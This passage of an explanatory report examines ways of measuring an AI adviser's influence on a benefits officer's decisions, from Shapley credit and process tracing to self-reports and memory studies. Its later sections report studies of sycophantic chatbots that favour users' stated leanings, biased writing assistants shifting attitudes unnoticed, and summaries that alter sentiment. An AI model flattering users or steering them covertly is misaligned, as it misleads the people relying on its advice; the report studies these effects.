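| Switches on 12 claims, always rightly | 12 | 87 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 64% |
| Copies every recommendation | 20 | 85 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 64% |
| Switches on 12 claims, seven rightly and five wrongly | 12 | 77 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 69% |
| Never reads the advice | 0 | 75 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 70% |

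The AI's share of the credit is highest when the officer ignores its advice. Half of its credit depends on what it could have achieved alone, which is the same in every row. When the officer ignores the AI, the pair does worse than the AI alone, and the rule reduces her credit for the shortfall. An officer who copies all of the AI's advice gets almost as much credit as one who checks it, because the rule counts the 75 claims she could have decided correctly on her own.

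So the 64% is poor evidence of how much the AI influenced the officer's decisions. It mostly reflects how well each decides claims. An agency could track the AI's share for months and see no change, even if officers began signing whatever the model produced.

### A reason to work alone

An officer whose bonus depended on her Shapley credit would have a reason to turn the AI off. Working alone, she gets 75 claims right, 25 more than the coin, and receives credit for all 25. Together, she and the AI get 87 right, but her credit falls to 13.5.

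Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that this problem is general. They consider a creator who can produce a result in several ways, such as by writing new software or building on somebody else's. The resulting versions may differ in their value to society and in how much other people contributed to them. A credit rule then divides the value of the version the creator chose.

Doron-Arad and Mossel show that the four axioms still single out the Shapley value in this setting, and that it depends only on the chosen version, so other ways of getting the result cannot affect anyone's credit. Their example is the sum of the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which Euler derived in 1735 using Newton's identities. Somebody later found a simple geometric proof based on Pythagoras' theorem, but under the axioms Pythagoras gets no credit for Euler's result.

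The same restriction can make a creator prefer the worst option. In the proof, one version has very little value but is entirely the creator's own work, while the others are worth far more but depend entirely on somebody else. The creator gets a little credit for the poor version and none for the others, so a creator who wants credit picks the poor one. This holds however small the poor version's value is. The proof requires only a condition weaker than full additivity, which is that overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when taken together.

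Some rules avoid this. One divides the value of the chosen version equally among everybody who could have contributed to any version. The creator's share is then a fixed fraction of the total, so the creator does best by choosing the most valuable version. Under this rule, the officer and the AI would each receive 18.5 of the 37 claims, and she would gain nothing by turning the AI off, since her share would fall to 12.5, half of 25. But she and the AI would also receive equal credit if one of them had contributed almost nothing. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare this to a list of citations, which acknowledges earlier work without giving it numerical weights.

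Under their result, the agency can still consider other possibilities when it sets up the calculation. Suppose the officer could have found some of the resignation letters with a keyword search, which would have raised her score for working alone from 75 to 80. If the agency counts the search as part of working alone, the AI's credit drops from 23.5 to 21 and its share from 64% to 57%. But once the agency has fixed the scores, the axioms don't let it reduce the AI's credit further on the grounds that a search would also have worked.

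### Skill, luck and decisive moves

The calculation so far credits the AI for being right, whether it reasoned well or guessed. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) addresses a similar problem for software that learns from rewards. The software takes many actions before it gets a reward, and its training method has to work out which of them deserve credit.

One of their test cases begins with a choice between two branches. On the skill branch, the software's last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, the reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever the last action is. A good method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, even when the reward is 1.

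Li and colleagues replay the original events but replace some of the actions with those of a baseline policy. Chance events keep their original outcomes as long as the replay follows the original course. Once it departs from that course, the method draws new outcomes. The difference between the original reward and the replay's reward is the joint effect of the replaced actions, and the Shapley formula divides it among them. Of the methods they compared on this case, only theirs assigned all the credit correctly. In a 100-step version with random noise added to the rewards, it also learned to choose the skill branch more reliably than the other methods. Without the noise, several of them did as well or better.

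The choice of baseline matters here too, and Li and colleagues conclude that it "determines the causal story". In another test, the software must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, which takes 13 steps. When the baseline is random behaviour, nearly every step gets similar credit, because a single mistake would usually have spoiled the attempt. The other baseline always heads for the goal by the shortest path and ignores walls. It would have walked correctly once the door was open, so those steps get almost no credit. Most of the credit goes to picking up the key, unlocking the door and some of the earlier steps.

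A simulator can restore the exact state before an action and try a different one, but an officer can't unread the AI's advice. Replay is easier with teams made up only of language models. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose replaying a team's conversation up to the first message from the model they want to remove, then letting the others continue without it. They welcome negative credit as a way to penalise a model that makes the team worse. Their proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiments.

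*Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley credit on teams of AI agents. Three copies of GPT-5, each playing a different medical specialist, discussed cases of rare disease for up to three rounds before a coordinator ranked the possible diagnoses. The researchers scored the remarks in 30 cases, turned the top-scoring quarter into written advice and gave it to teams working on other cases. If a scoring method picked out useful remarks, these later teams should diagnose better.

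The correct disease came first on the list in 40% of cases with leave-one-out credit, 39% with a simpler method in which a language model rated each remark, and 35% with Shapley credit. The three methods were almost equal at placing the correct disease in the top ten.

Hu and colleagues found that Shapley credit favoured remarks that kept the discussion coherent, such as those combining the other specialists' comments. Such remarks help a little in almost any group, so they score well when credit is averaged over groups. A remark that settles the diagnosis may matter a great deal in one group and very little in others, which lowers its average. Part of the shortfall may also come from estimation, since the researchers sampled joining orders instead of calculating the value exactly.

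The Shapley value is easy to calculate exactly for one officer and one AI, but it still involves averaging. Leave-one-out credit shows clearly that the AI rescued 12 decisions and the officer two, while the Shapley value mixes these rescues with the 70 claims that either could have handled. Hu and colleagues recommend the Shapley value when fairness matters most and the budget allows, and leave-one-out credit as the default when precision and efficiency matter.

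### When contributions interact

All these rules assume that a joint result can be divided into separate contributions. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argues that often it can't. If two men each lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be meaningless. Similarly, nobody can say how many inches of a plant's height came from fertiliser and how many from water.

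Lewontin, a geneticist writing about genes and environment, claimed that when causes interact to produce a single event, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to each of them. More data wouldn't help, because when one person mixes the mortar for a wall and another lays the bricks, the mixer has no separate share of the wall to measure.

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, a reprint of a 1988 paper) begins with a case where it makes sense to ask which cause contributed more, that of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. One law gives the gravitational force from the masses, and another gives the electrical force from the charges. The two forces add up, so there is a fact about how much each supplied. No comparable laws give separate amounts of correctness for an officer and an AI.

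The difficulty is clearest when the two contributions multiply. Suppose the AI must find the decisive document in a long file and the officer must interpret it. The AI finds it in 80% of files and the officer interprets it correctly half the time, so together they succeed in 40%. Neither can succeed alone, so the Shapley value credits each with 20 percentage points. If a better model found the document every time, the success rate would rise to 50% and each would get 25. The split is always equal, however good or bad either of them is.

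If both factors have some effect alone, the division of credit depends on the scale used to measure output. Suppose an untrained officer without an AI handles one claim a day, training doubles this, and the AI multiplies it by ten. A trained officer with the AI then handles 20 claims, and the Shapley value assigns 13.5 of the 19 extra claims, or 71%, to the AI. If the agency instead measures growth in percentage terms by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, the AI's share is 77%, and nothing about the office makes either scale the correct one.

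In the running example, the interaction is an overlap. The officer alone gains 25 claims over the coin and the AI alone gains 35, which is 23 more than the pair gains. The Shapley value takes half of the 23 from each:

officer's credit = 25 − 11.5 = 13.5

AI's credit = 35 − 11.5 = 23.5

The 25, the 35 and the 23 follow from the scores, but the even split of the 23 comes from the symmetry axiom. Further study of the officer or the AI could not show that the split should have been 10 and 13.

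### Explaining variation instead

Scientists often respond to this problem by asking about differences between cases. For example, they can ask how much of the variation in height across a population goes with variation in genes, even though they can't say how much of one person's height comes from genes. The usual method is the analysis of variance, which splits the variation into a part for each factor, a part for their interaction and a remainder. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes it as widely accepted that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment alone in one individual, although one may well explain more of the variation in a population.

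Lewontin's objection is that this changes the question, and that the new answer holds only for the population studied. Suppose an agency has equal numbers of new and experienced officers and uses two AI models:

| | New officer | Experienced officer |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60% correct | 80% correct |
| Newer model | 85% correct | 87% correct |

Experience adds 20 points with the older model and two with the newer one. The agency's estimate of how much its officers matter will therefore depend on which model most of them use. If everyone has the newer model, the analysis will attribute none of the variation to the AI, because the model doesn't vary between officers. Yet replacing the newer model with the older one would lower a new officer's performance by 25 points.

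Lewontin also warns that removing a source of variation can increase the total. If nine in ten officers of each kind have the newer model, the variance in accuracy is about 34. Giving everyone the older model would remove every difference in AI, but the variance would rise to 100, because new and experienced officers differ more in accuracy when they use the older model. The share of the variance associated with the AI is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the agency changed the AI.

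### Do causes contribute in degrees?

Some philosophers think that causes can contribute to different extents even to a single event. In *Causal Contribution*, Kaiserman (2016) argues that something either is a cause or is not, but that one cause can contribute more than another to an effect. If Alice, Bob and several friends surround a tree, it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did, but she may have contributed more to the surrounding, for instance by covering a longer stretch. Kaiserman analyses contribution in terms of probability. In *Partial Liability* (2017), he argues that people who cause a loss should be liable only in proportion to their contribution, so a measure of contribution would affect how much each person owes.

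Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, using their own paper as the example. The five philosophers imagine that one of them had the guiding idea but did almost no work, another put in most of the hours on replaceable tasks such as the bibliography, and a third wrote most of the words. If someone asks who contributed more, they reply "contributed more what?" They can say who contributed more time, words or ideas, but not who did "more causing".

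Credit is hard to divide partly because a cause can rank high on one measure and low on another. A forest fire needs oxygen, but oxygen is always present and fires are rare, so oxygen is far from sufficient. Lightning comes much closer to being sufficient, though a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway. Oxygen therefore ranks higher if we measure how necessary each cause was, and lightning if we measure how close each was to sufficient. Similarly, an officer's signature may be necessary for every refusal but have no effect on which claims fail.

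Anyone can still use a particular measure, and Baron and colleagues suggest doing so without the intermediate claim about degrees of causation. If one company director is more responsible for a bankruptcy because he lost more of the money, we can say that without adding that he was "more of a cause". An agency could likewise report that it would make 12 fewer correct decisions without the AI, and make no claim about the AI's share of the causation.

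They also argue that the various respects can't be combined into one overall ranking. They rely on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of candidates can simultaneously accept every pattern of rankings, follow the voters when they all agree, compare any two candidates without regard to the others, and avoid letting one voter decide everything. The same result applies if we replace voters with respects such as necessity and sufficiency, and candidates with causes.

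This argument has less force for a joint decision between one person and one AI, because Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates. With only an officer and an AI to rank, the agency could count the respects in which each is ahead, and this would satisfy all four conditions. The problem returns if the agency also wants to rank the supervisor who wrote the guidance or the company that built the model. Even with two parties, a ranking would show only which contributed more, not whether the AI's share was 64%.

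Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that people reason about causation in degrees all the time and do it consistently. In experiments on team contests, participants rated how much each member contributed to the result. When one high score was enough to win, participants gave each high scorer a lower rating if there were three than if there was only one. Baron and colleagues suspect that such ratings express how sure people are that something was a cause at all. Illari and colleagues answer with an experiment about businesses that dumped waste, in which some participants were completely confident that a particular business was a weak cause.

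Illari and colleagues see no need for one correct measure. A person with diabetes whose blood sugar has dropped too low could list dozens of causes, but to prevent another drop, they need to know which mattered most. One measure might rank the causes by how much they raised the chance of the drop, another by how severe they made it, and both would be useful. But Illari and colleagues take no position on whether degrees of causation exist apart from their uses, and they agree with Baron and colleagues that such degrees can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. The two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest, since neither supports the idea that an AI's contribution to a refusal has a single true size.

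### Shapley shares as a convention

The Shapley value can still be useful if people treat it as a way to agree on a split, not as a measurement of what each party caused. Suppose two people share a taxi that costs $36. Alone, one would have paid $20 and the other $30. Under the Shapley value they would pay $13 and $23, so each saves $7 and has little reason to object. Their agreement is enough to make the split reasonable, even though there is no fact about how much of the journey each of them caused.

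An agency could make a similar agreement with a company that wants payment in proportion to what its AI adds. The two sides would have to agree on the baseline, what counts as working alone and how to measure success. The axioms would then determine the split, and would give both sides a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on whom it favors. Lewontin's objection wouldn't matter much here, since a contract can divide money without assuming that the causes of a decision can be divided.

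But the convention depends on axioms that can be disputed. Doron-Arad and Mossel find additivity harder to defend than efficiency or nullity, because different pieces of work may depend on one another. Symmetry treats the officer and the AI as interchangeable whenever their scores match, although only the officer can explain the decision at an appeal. An agreement between the agency and the company also doesn't bind the claimant, who never accepted the baseline or the axioms. If the agency told her that the AI deserved 64% of the credit for its officers' accuracy, she would have no reason to accept this as an account of who decided her claim.

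## What do records of the process show?

In process tracing, an investigator uses records of a single decision to reconstruct what the officer asked, what the model returned, what she opened next and when she signed. This doesn't require a trial or a recorded first judgement. It can also show where a reason came from when the choice never changed, as with the officer who meant to refuse all along because of a missing form.

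The method comes from political science, where researchers often want to explain a single event, such as a war, that they can't run again. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as "the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's hypotheses, and suggests that a timeline can be a good place to start. An invented timeline for the officer's refusal might look like this:

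| Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Case system | Officer opens the claim form and the employer's statement |
| 10:14 | Chat log | She describes the claim and asks whether to approve it |
| 10:15 | Chat log | The model recommends refusal because the claimant appears to have resigned |
| 10:17 | Case system | She opens the resignation letter for the first time |
| 10:24 | Edit history | She types the reason for refusal |
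| 10:31 | Case system | She signs |

Judging by the order of events, the model's answer probably led her to open the letter. But the timeline can't rule out that she would have opened it before signing anyway.

### What each record captures

A chat log preserves the exact words and their order, but nothing that happened outside the chat. It would include the model's remark about the resignation but not the seven minutes the officer spent on the letter. An edit history distinguishes typed text from pasted text, so it would show if a colleague pasted the model's paragraph into the refusal, but not if they retyped it. Timings are most useful for ruling things out. Someone who had a 40-page file open for 20 seconds can't have read it all, but a long pause could mean careful reading or a phone call.

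Eye tracking can show that the officer looked at the sentence about the resignation, but not that she believed it. Having people think aloud, as the physicians described earlier did with their diagnoses, comes closer to recording the reasoning itself, but few offices could ask for it on every claim.

The records that software keeps automatically are less detailed. According to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), existing systems log calls to the model or the actions of an AI agent, but not the state of the user's own work or what the user made of the answer. *LLMography* (2026) finds a similar gap in PROV, a web standard for describing how a document or dataset came about. PROV has categories for things, activities and agents, but it doesn't specify how to represent a correction, a rejected alternative or a human check. An investigator would need such details to tell whether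 an officer examined the model's argument or simply accepted it.

Detailed logs can reveal influence that a count of pasted words would miss. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) draws on logs from 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about the effect of social media on society, and on interviews with 19 writers as their sessions were replayed to them. An assistant built on GPT-3, instructed to take one side, suggested text whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. A topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay if the assistant had suggested something on it, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers were taking up suggested ideas and developing them in their own words. But some of the association may run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed.

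### Testing a claim against the evidence

A record supports a claim only to the extent that the record would probably have looked different if the claim were false. Collier describes four tests based on this idea and illustrates them with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies from a blow to the head.

In a hoop test, the evidence must be present if the claim is true, so failing the test eliminates the claim. Somebody drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of Straker's household could have added the curry. This eliminates Simpson, a stranger who had been lurking around the stable. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. Passing the test confirms the claim, while failing it weakens the claim only modestly. The curry is a smoking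 gun for the theory that the plot began in Straker's household.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a claim somewhat more or less plausible. For example, the dog did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew the visitor but doesn't prove it. Doubly decisive evidence confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A single clue is rarely doubly decisive, but several together may be. Holmes concludes that the horse killed Straker largely because he has ruled out the other suspects.

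Suppose an investigator suspects that the officer took her reason for refusal from the model's answer. If she did, the answer must have reached her before she wrote the reason, so the timestamps serve as a hoop test. If the model had misread the date of the resignation and the refusal letter contained the same wrong date, that would be a smoking gun. Finding the phrase "left voluntarily" in both would be much weaker evidence, because officers use it routinely.

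In an addendum from 2019, Collier recommends newer versions of the method that treat these tests as matters of degree. They use Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability if it is false)

The following table uses invented probabilities and assumes that the investigator starts out 50% sure of the claim:

| Evidence | Probability if the reason came from the AI | Probability if it did not | Confidence if the evidence is found | Confidence if it is not |
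|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer arrived before she wrote the reason (hoop) | 99% | 60% | 62% | 2% |
| The refusal repeats the model's wrong date (smoking gun) | 20% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 44% |
| She wrote the reason within ten minutes of the answer (straw in the wind) | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |

These probabilities depend on what the investigator already knows. Holmes finds a surgical knife on Straker's body. Collier notes that the knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if such knives are extremely unusual, but only a straw in the wind if they are somewhat unusual. Similarly, the wrong date would prove little if the employer's statement contained the same mistake.

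Missing evidence also needs interpretation. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an example from Bennett and Checkel: if you feel for change in your pocket and find none, that is strong evidence that there is none. An empty chat log is equally strong evidence that the officer didn't consult an AI if the agency's system was the only one she could have used, but it is weak evidence if she had a chatbot on her phone.

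An investigator should also consider other explanations, and more than one may be true. The officer may have refused because of both the resignation and a missing form. Evidence that the model supplied the first reason would not rule out the second, nor would it show whether she would have refused because of the missing form alone.

### Tracing a conversation automatically

Working through records by hand is feasible for an investigator with one claim, but not for an agency with thousands of chats. CoTrace, a tool Kim and colleagues built for their study of 638 conversations, automates part of the work. It represents a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of yes-or-no requirements that a reader could check. For a one-day Manhattan itinerary, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch.

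A language model first divides every message into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. It then extracts the requirements and records who created, revised or deleted them. To find out what prompted a requirement, the tool looks for earlier messages with similar content, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. The language model judges whether actions in those messages influenced the requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and scores the influence from 1 to 5. Adding up the scores gives each party's contribution:

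contribution of a party = sum of the influence scores of that party's actions, over all requirements

The tool calculates the AI's share separately for shaping and executing. Suppose the officer mentions a resignation, and the model replies that the refusal letter must state the resignation date. The model gets 5 points for creating the requirement. If both actions count as shaping and the officer's remark gets 1 point for prompting the requirement, the AI's share of the shaping is 83%. If the remark gets 3 points, the share is 63%.

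The 638 conversations came from a public collection covering five chatbot platforms and involved programming, data analysis, writing or planning. The AI models accounted for 96–99% of execution and, depending on the task, 11–26% of goal shaping. Although users did most of the goal shaping, in data analysis the models eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

Models also influenced requirements that users stated themselves. Kim and colleagues examined 30 of these and found that 18 arose after the model had given the user something to react to, such as a draft, background or a plan. Counting who first stated each requirement would attribute all 18 to the user.

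The AI's share depends heavily on how people ask for help. Kim and colleagues tested this by having language models play the users as well as the assistants, with 96 sessions for each kind of user:

| Simulated user | Requirements created by the user | Requirements created by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 31% |
| Steers with open questions and invitations | 49% | 51% |
| Vague about what they want | 30% | 70% |

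The size of the effect is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues analysed their two software set-ups separately, vagueness raised the assistant's share by 32 points in one and 18 in the other, both less than the 39 points in the table. The set-up itself also mattered. In another 288 simulated sessions, the assistant created 24.5% of the requirements when it could act without comment, and 42.9% when it had to send a message before each action.

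An officer who types "deal with this claim" leaves the model more to decide than one who lists the points the decision must address. If the AI's share rose across an agency, the cause might be a new model, hurried officers or a change in the software. The rise also would not show whether the work had improved, because the number of requirements in the simulations had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

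### How far to trust the scores

One of CoTrace's creators checked samples from 37 conversations by hand and judged 97% of the extracted goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels to be correct. This check could not detect entries that the tool had missed. Six of the nine incorrect influence labels credited the wrong party. For example, the tool sometimes credited the user with most of the shaping when the user had given a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirements.

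Kim and colleagues also corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, and their main findings mostly held. This result is reassuring about careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but less reassuring about a consistent tendency to credit one side.

The results can change considerably depending on which language model is the judge. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to something the assistant had written, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B traced 77%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 ranked conversations fairly similarly by how much the users had shaped them, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but judges can rank conversations alike and still give different estimates of the AI's share in each.

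CoTrace could also give the AI little credit for shaping the officer's decision, even though its advice changed her mind. Kim and colleagues instruct the judging model not to count advice or one-off decisions as requirements. This makes sense for an itinerary or a computer program, where the requirements describe what the user wants to end up with. But when the officer asks whether to approve the claim, the AI's recommendation to refuse is advice, so the tool would probably record it as execution of her request.

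A more basic limit is that the scores are a language model's judgements about text. They reflect which message came first and how closely a later one resembles it, but not whether the later one depended on it. Two officers could have identical chats even if one had already found the resignation letter and was testing whether the model would notice the resignation too, while the other had missed it. CoTrace would give both chats the same scores, although the AI would have changed only the second officer's decision.

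Much of a person's contribution may never appear in the chat. Kim and colleagues asked 10 people to plan a trip with a language model and then showed them CoTrace's analysis. One participant had used the model's suggestions as a starting point and picked the ones they liked. The tool reported that the participant had done nothing, and the participant objected that it missed "the cognitive work of choosing between the items". An officer who reads three arguments from the model and rejects two does the same kind of work.

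After seeing the tool's scores, participants lowered their rating of their own contribution to carrying out the task by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale, and nine of the 10 said they had noticed something new about the collaboration. Some had probably overrated themselves before, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have moved their ratings toward the scores they had just seen.

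People can also read the same trace and reach opposite verdicts. Two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, reviewed two students' chats about an assignment, first as raw logs and then with CoTrace. The tool led them to revise their estimates of how much a student had relied on AI in three of the four reviews. They saw broadly similar patterns of use, yet one gave a student a mark of 0 and the other kept the original mark of 100. They seem to have disagreed about how much help is acceptable, and a more accurate trace would not have resolved that disagreement.

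### Can people report the influence themselves?

Asking the officer whether the AI influenced her would be simpler, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often can't answer such questions accurately. When people explain a judgement, they may be relying on a general theory about what would plausibly cause it rather than remembering how they reached it.

People may not notice that they have changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which participants wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had a free choice moved toward the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion. An officer who first leaned toward approval might also sincerely recall that she had favoured refusal from the start.

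Nisbett and Wilson expect such reports to be accurate when an influence is both noticeable and a plausible cause of the response. A recommendation to refuse, displayed in a chat window, meets both conditions, but an omission from a summary does not. That may be why the asylum officials in the Home Office pilot felt no influence.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that a reanalysis of one related experiment showed participants did have some access to them. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, presents Nisbett and Wilson's dispute with the psychologists Ericsson and Simon as typical of polarised views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended reports in which people say what they are thinking while they work. Such reports are easier to trust than explanations given afterwards, so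 an officer's running commentary would be better evidence than her statement at an appeal.

In experiments with AI, people have similarly failed to notice what influenced them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, some of whom wrote about social issues with an assistant that suggested biased completions. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, but most were unaware of the bias and of its effect on them. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed felt in full control because they could always edit the text. They did control which words stayed, but the assistant had often suggested what to write about.

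People sometimes notice an AI's influence on them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants found it easier to detect an AI that worked their personal information into its arguments than one that adapted its style to them, and they reported feeling more influenced by it. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people report influences that stand out. But noticing did not stop the participants from moving toward the AI's advice.

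*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared what people found helpful with what changed their ratings. In the study, 278 people rated four products, such as a camera and a dog leash, before and after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, then ranked the two sources by helpfulness. In about two-thirds of cases, they ranked the source that had changed their ratings more as more helpful. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the AI summary had changed their ratings more, and the reverse was true in only about 5%.

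Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the AI's influence. That is plausible, but a source can be helpful without changing a rating. Suppose someone reads a glowing AI summary, raises a rating to the maximum and then reads equally glowing reviews. The reviews can't raise the rating any further, so they appear to have no influence, even if they were the reason the person trusted the summary. Either source would have been enough on its own to produce the rating, and the person who called the reviews more helpful might be right.

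### Remembering whose idea it was

An appeal may take place weeks after the decision, so the officer would also have to remember where her reason came from. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this kind of memory with 184 people. Participants came up with short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether they had used AI for the idea and for the wording. The table gives the estimated chance that they answered correctly:

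| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, a higher error rate than random guessing would give. They also made the opposite mistake, crediting the AI with their own ideas 36% of the time when the chatbot had written them up. An agency that relied on officers' memories could therefore understate or overstate the AI's part.

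The officer resembles the participants in the second row, since the model flagged the resignation and she wrote the reason herself. She might remember better than they did, because they produced 40 brief ideas in a single session and had no stake in any of them. But an officer who decides dozens of similar claims each week could also mix them up. The University of Bayreuth, where some of the researchers work, points out that anyone who has to disclose their use of AI later needs to remember accurately how they produced the content.

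Asking the officer how sure she is would not help much. When the chatbot supplied an idea and participants wrote it up themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had done everything alone. For these ideas, the more confident answers were slightly less likely to be right.

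## Do these measures still make sense when the adviser is a conversational language model?

Researchers developed most of these measures for advice that is easy to identify, such as an estimate, a risk score or a red light. But in a conversation with a language model, the officer writes part of the text herself, the model may never make a recommendation, and the same question could get a different answer tomorrow. These differences make some measures much less reliable, while affecting others less.

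### Advice that repeats the person's own view

People often tell a chatbot which way they are leaning, and its answer then tends to favour that side. Researchers call this sycophancy, and many worry that it pushes people further in that direction.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing an investment or estimating a tax bill. Each participant did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, and were then randomly assigned to decide straight away, chat with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats opened with an editable, pre-written message stating the participant's leaning.

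The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chat narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference in arguments rose to 59 points and the gap hardly narrowed.

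Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something from the advice and allow for the amount of flattery they are used to. That fits their finding that the ordinary chatbot made answers more accurate in tasks with a right answer. But the tasks were short and mostly unfamiliar, so people may respond differently on questions they already feel strongly about.

The chat moved one group down by 0.11 standard deviations and the other up by 0.10, so a trial that recorded only the average choice would have found almost no effect, just as the agency's refusal rate did not show 600 changed decisions. Recording which way people lean is even more useful when the adviser is a chatbot, but it should be done outside the chat.

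To see what happens if it doesn't, suppose the officer in the running example tells the model her leaning on every claim. The model then goes along with her on half of the 20 claims where it would otherwise have disagreed. She still gives way in 60% of the disagreements that remain:

| | Model does not know her leaning | Model knows her leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on which they disagree at first | 20 | 10 |
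| Decisions the AI changes | 12 | 6 |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 60% |
| Final agreement rate | 92% | 96% |
| Influence index | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Machine's share, from entropy | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The AI now changes half as many decisions, and the influence index also falls by half. But the agreement rate and the machine's share go up, while the switch fraction stays the same. The weight of advice has a similar problem, because the model's figure has already moved toward hers.

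The best fix is to ask the model the same question again in a fresh chat, leaving out the officer's leaning or stating the opposite one. Conlon and Schwardmann did this with 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, and found the same tendency before participants had typed anything. An agency could run a neutral version of every prompt in the background and compare its answer with the one the officer received. The difference would show how much of the advice echoed her leaning, but not how she would have reacted to the neutral answer.

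Removing the leaning will not remove all of the person's influence. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that rewriting one user message in replays of real conversations shifted the assistant's next move across four models. Vague prompts also leave more of the goal for the model to fill in, as the CoTrace simulations showed.

### Influence without a recommendation

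Agreement rates, switch fractions and the weight of advice all require a recommendation, but people often don't ask for one. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort about 68,000 prompts from two public collections by what the user wanted. Its labels matched those of two human annotators in 72% and 74% of a test sample. Among personal questions about choosing an action, 44% in one collection and 45% in the other asked for the decision to be made or approved. The rest asked for something less, such as a list of options.

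The same study analysed about 140,000 messages that 52 people donated from their chat histories. For a given donor, the odds that a personal question was a request for a decision rose by about 24% a year. Requests for decisions were the donors' most common type of personal request overall, but ranked third in their own reports of how they used AI. A survey of officers might therefore understate how often they ask the model to decide.

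An AI can also change a choice without recommending anything. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), 70 people read either original product reviews or a language model's summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, not "32% more likely" as the university reports.

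For this result, the researchers asked people what they would do, and they chose reviews whose framing had changed dramatically in the summary. Across all the models they tested, about 26% of summaries changed the sentiment of the original. If the other summaries had no effect, the average effect over all summaries would probably be no more than about eight points. The models were also small or old by current standards.

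Nobody could calculate a switch fraction for these readers, because the summaries gave them no recommendation to agree or disagree with. An analyst could label each summary as favourable or unfavourable, but the labels would miss any influence a summary had by leaving out a fact. Counterfactual removal still works, and the 32 points come from that kind of comparison. It requires a stated replacement for the summary, which here was the original review. For the officer, it could be the full file or a summary by a colleague, who would also leave things out. A summary can have a large effect even where the law exempts tools that only summarise.

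### When the conversation changes the goal

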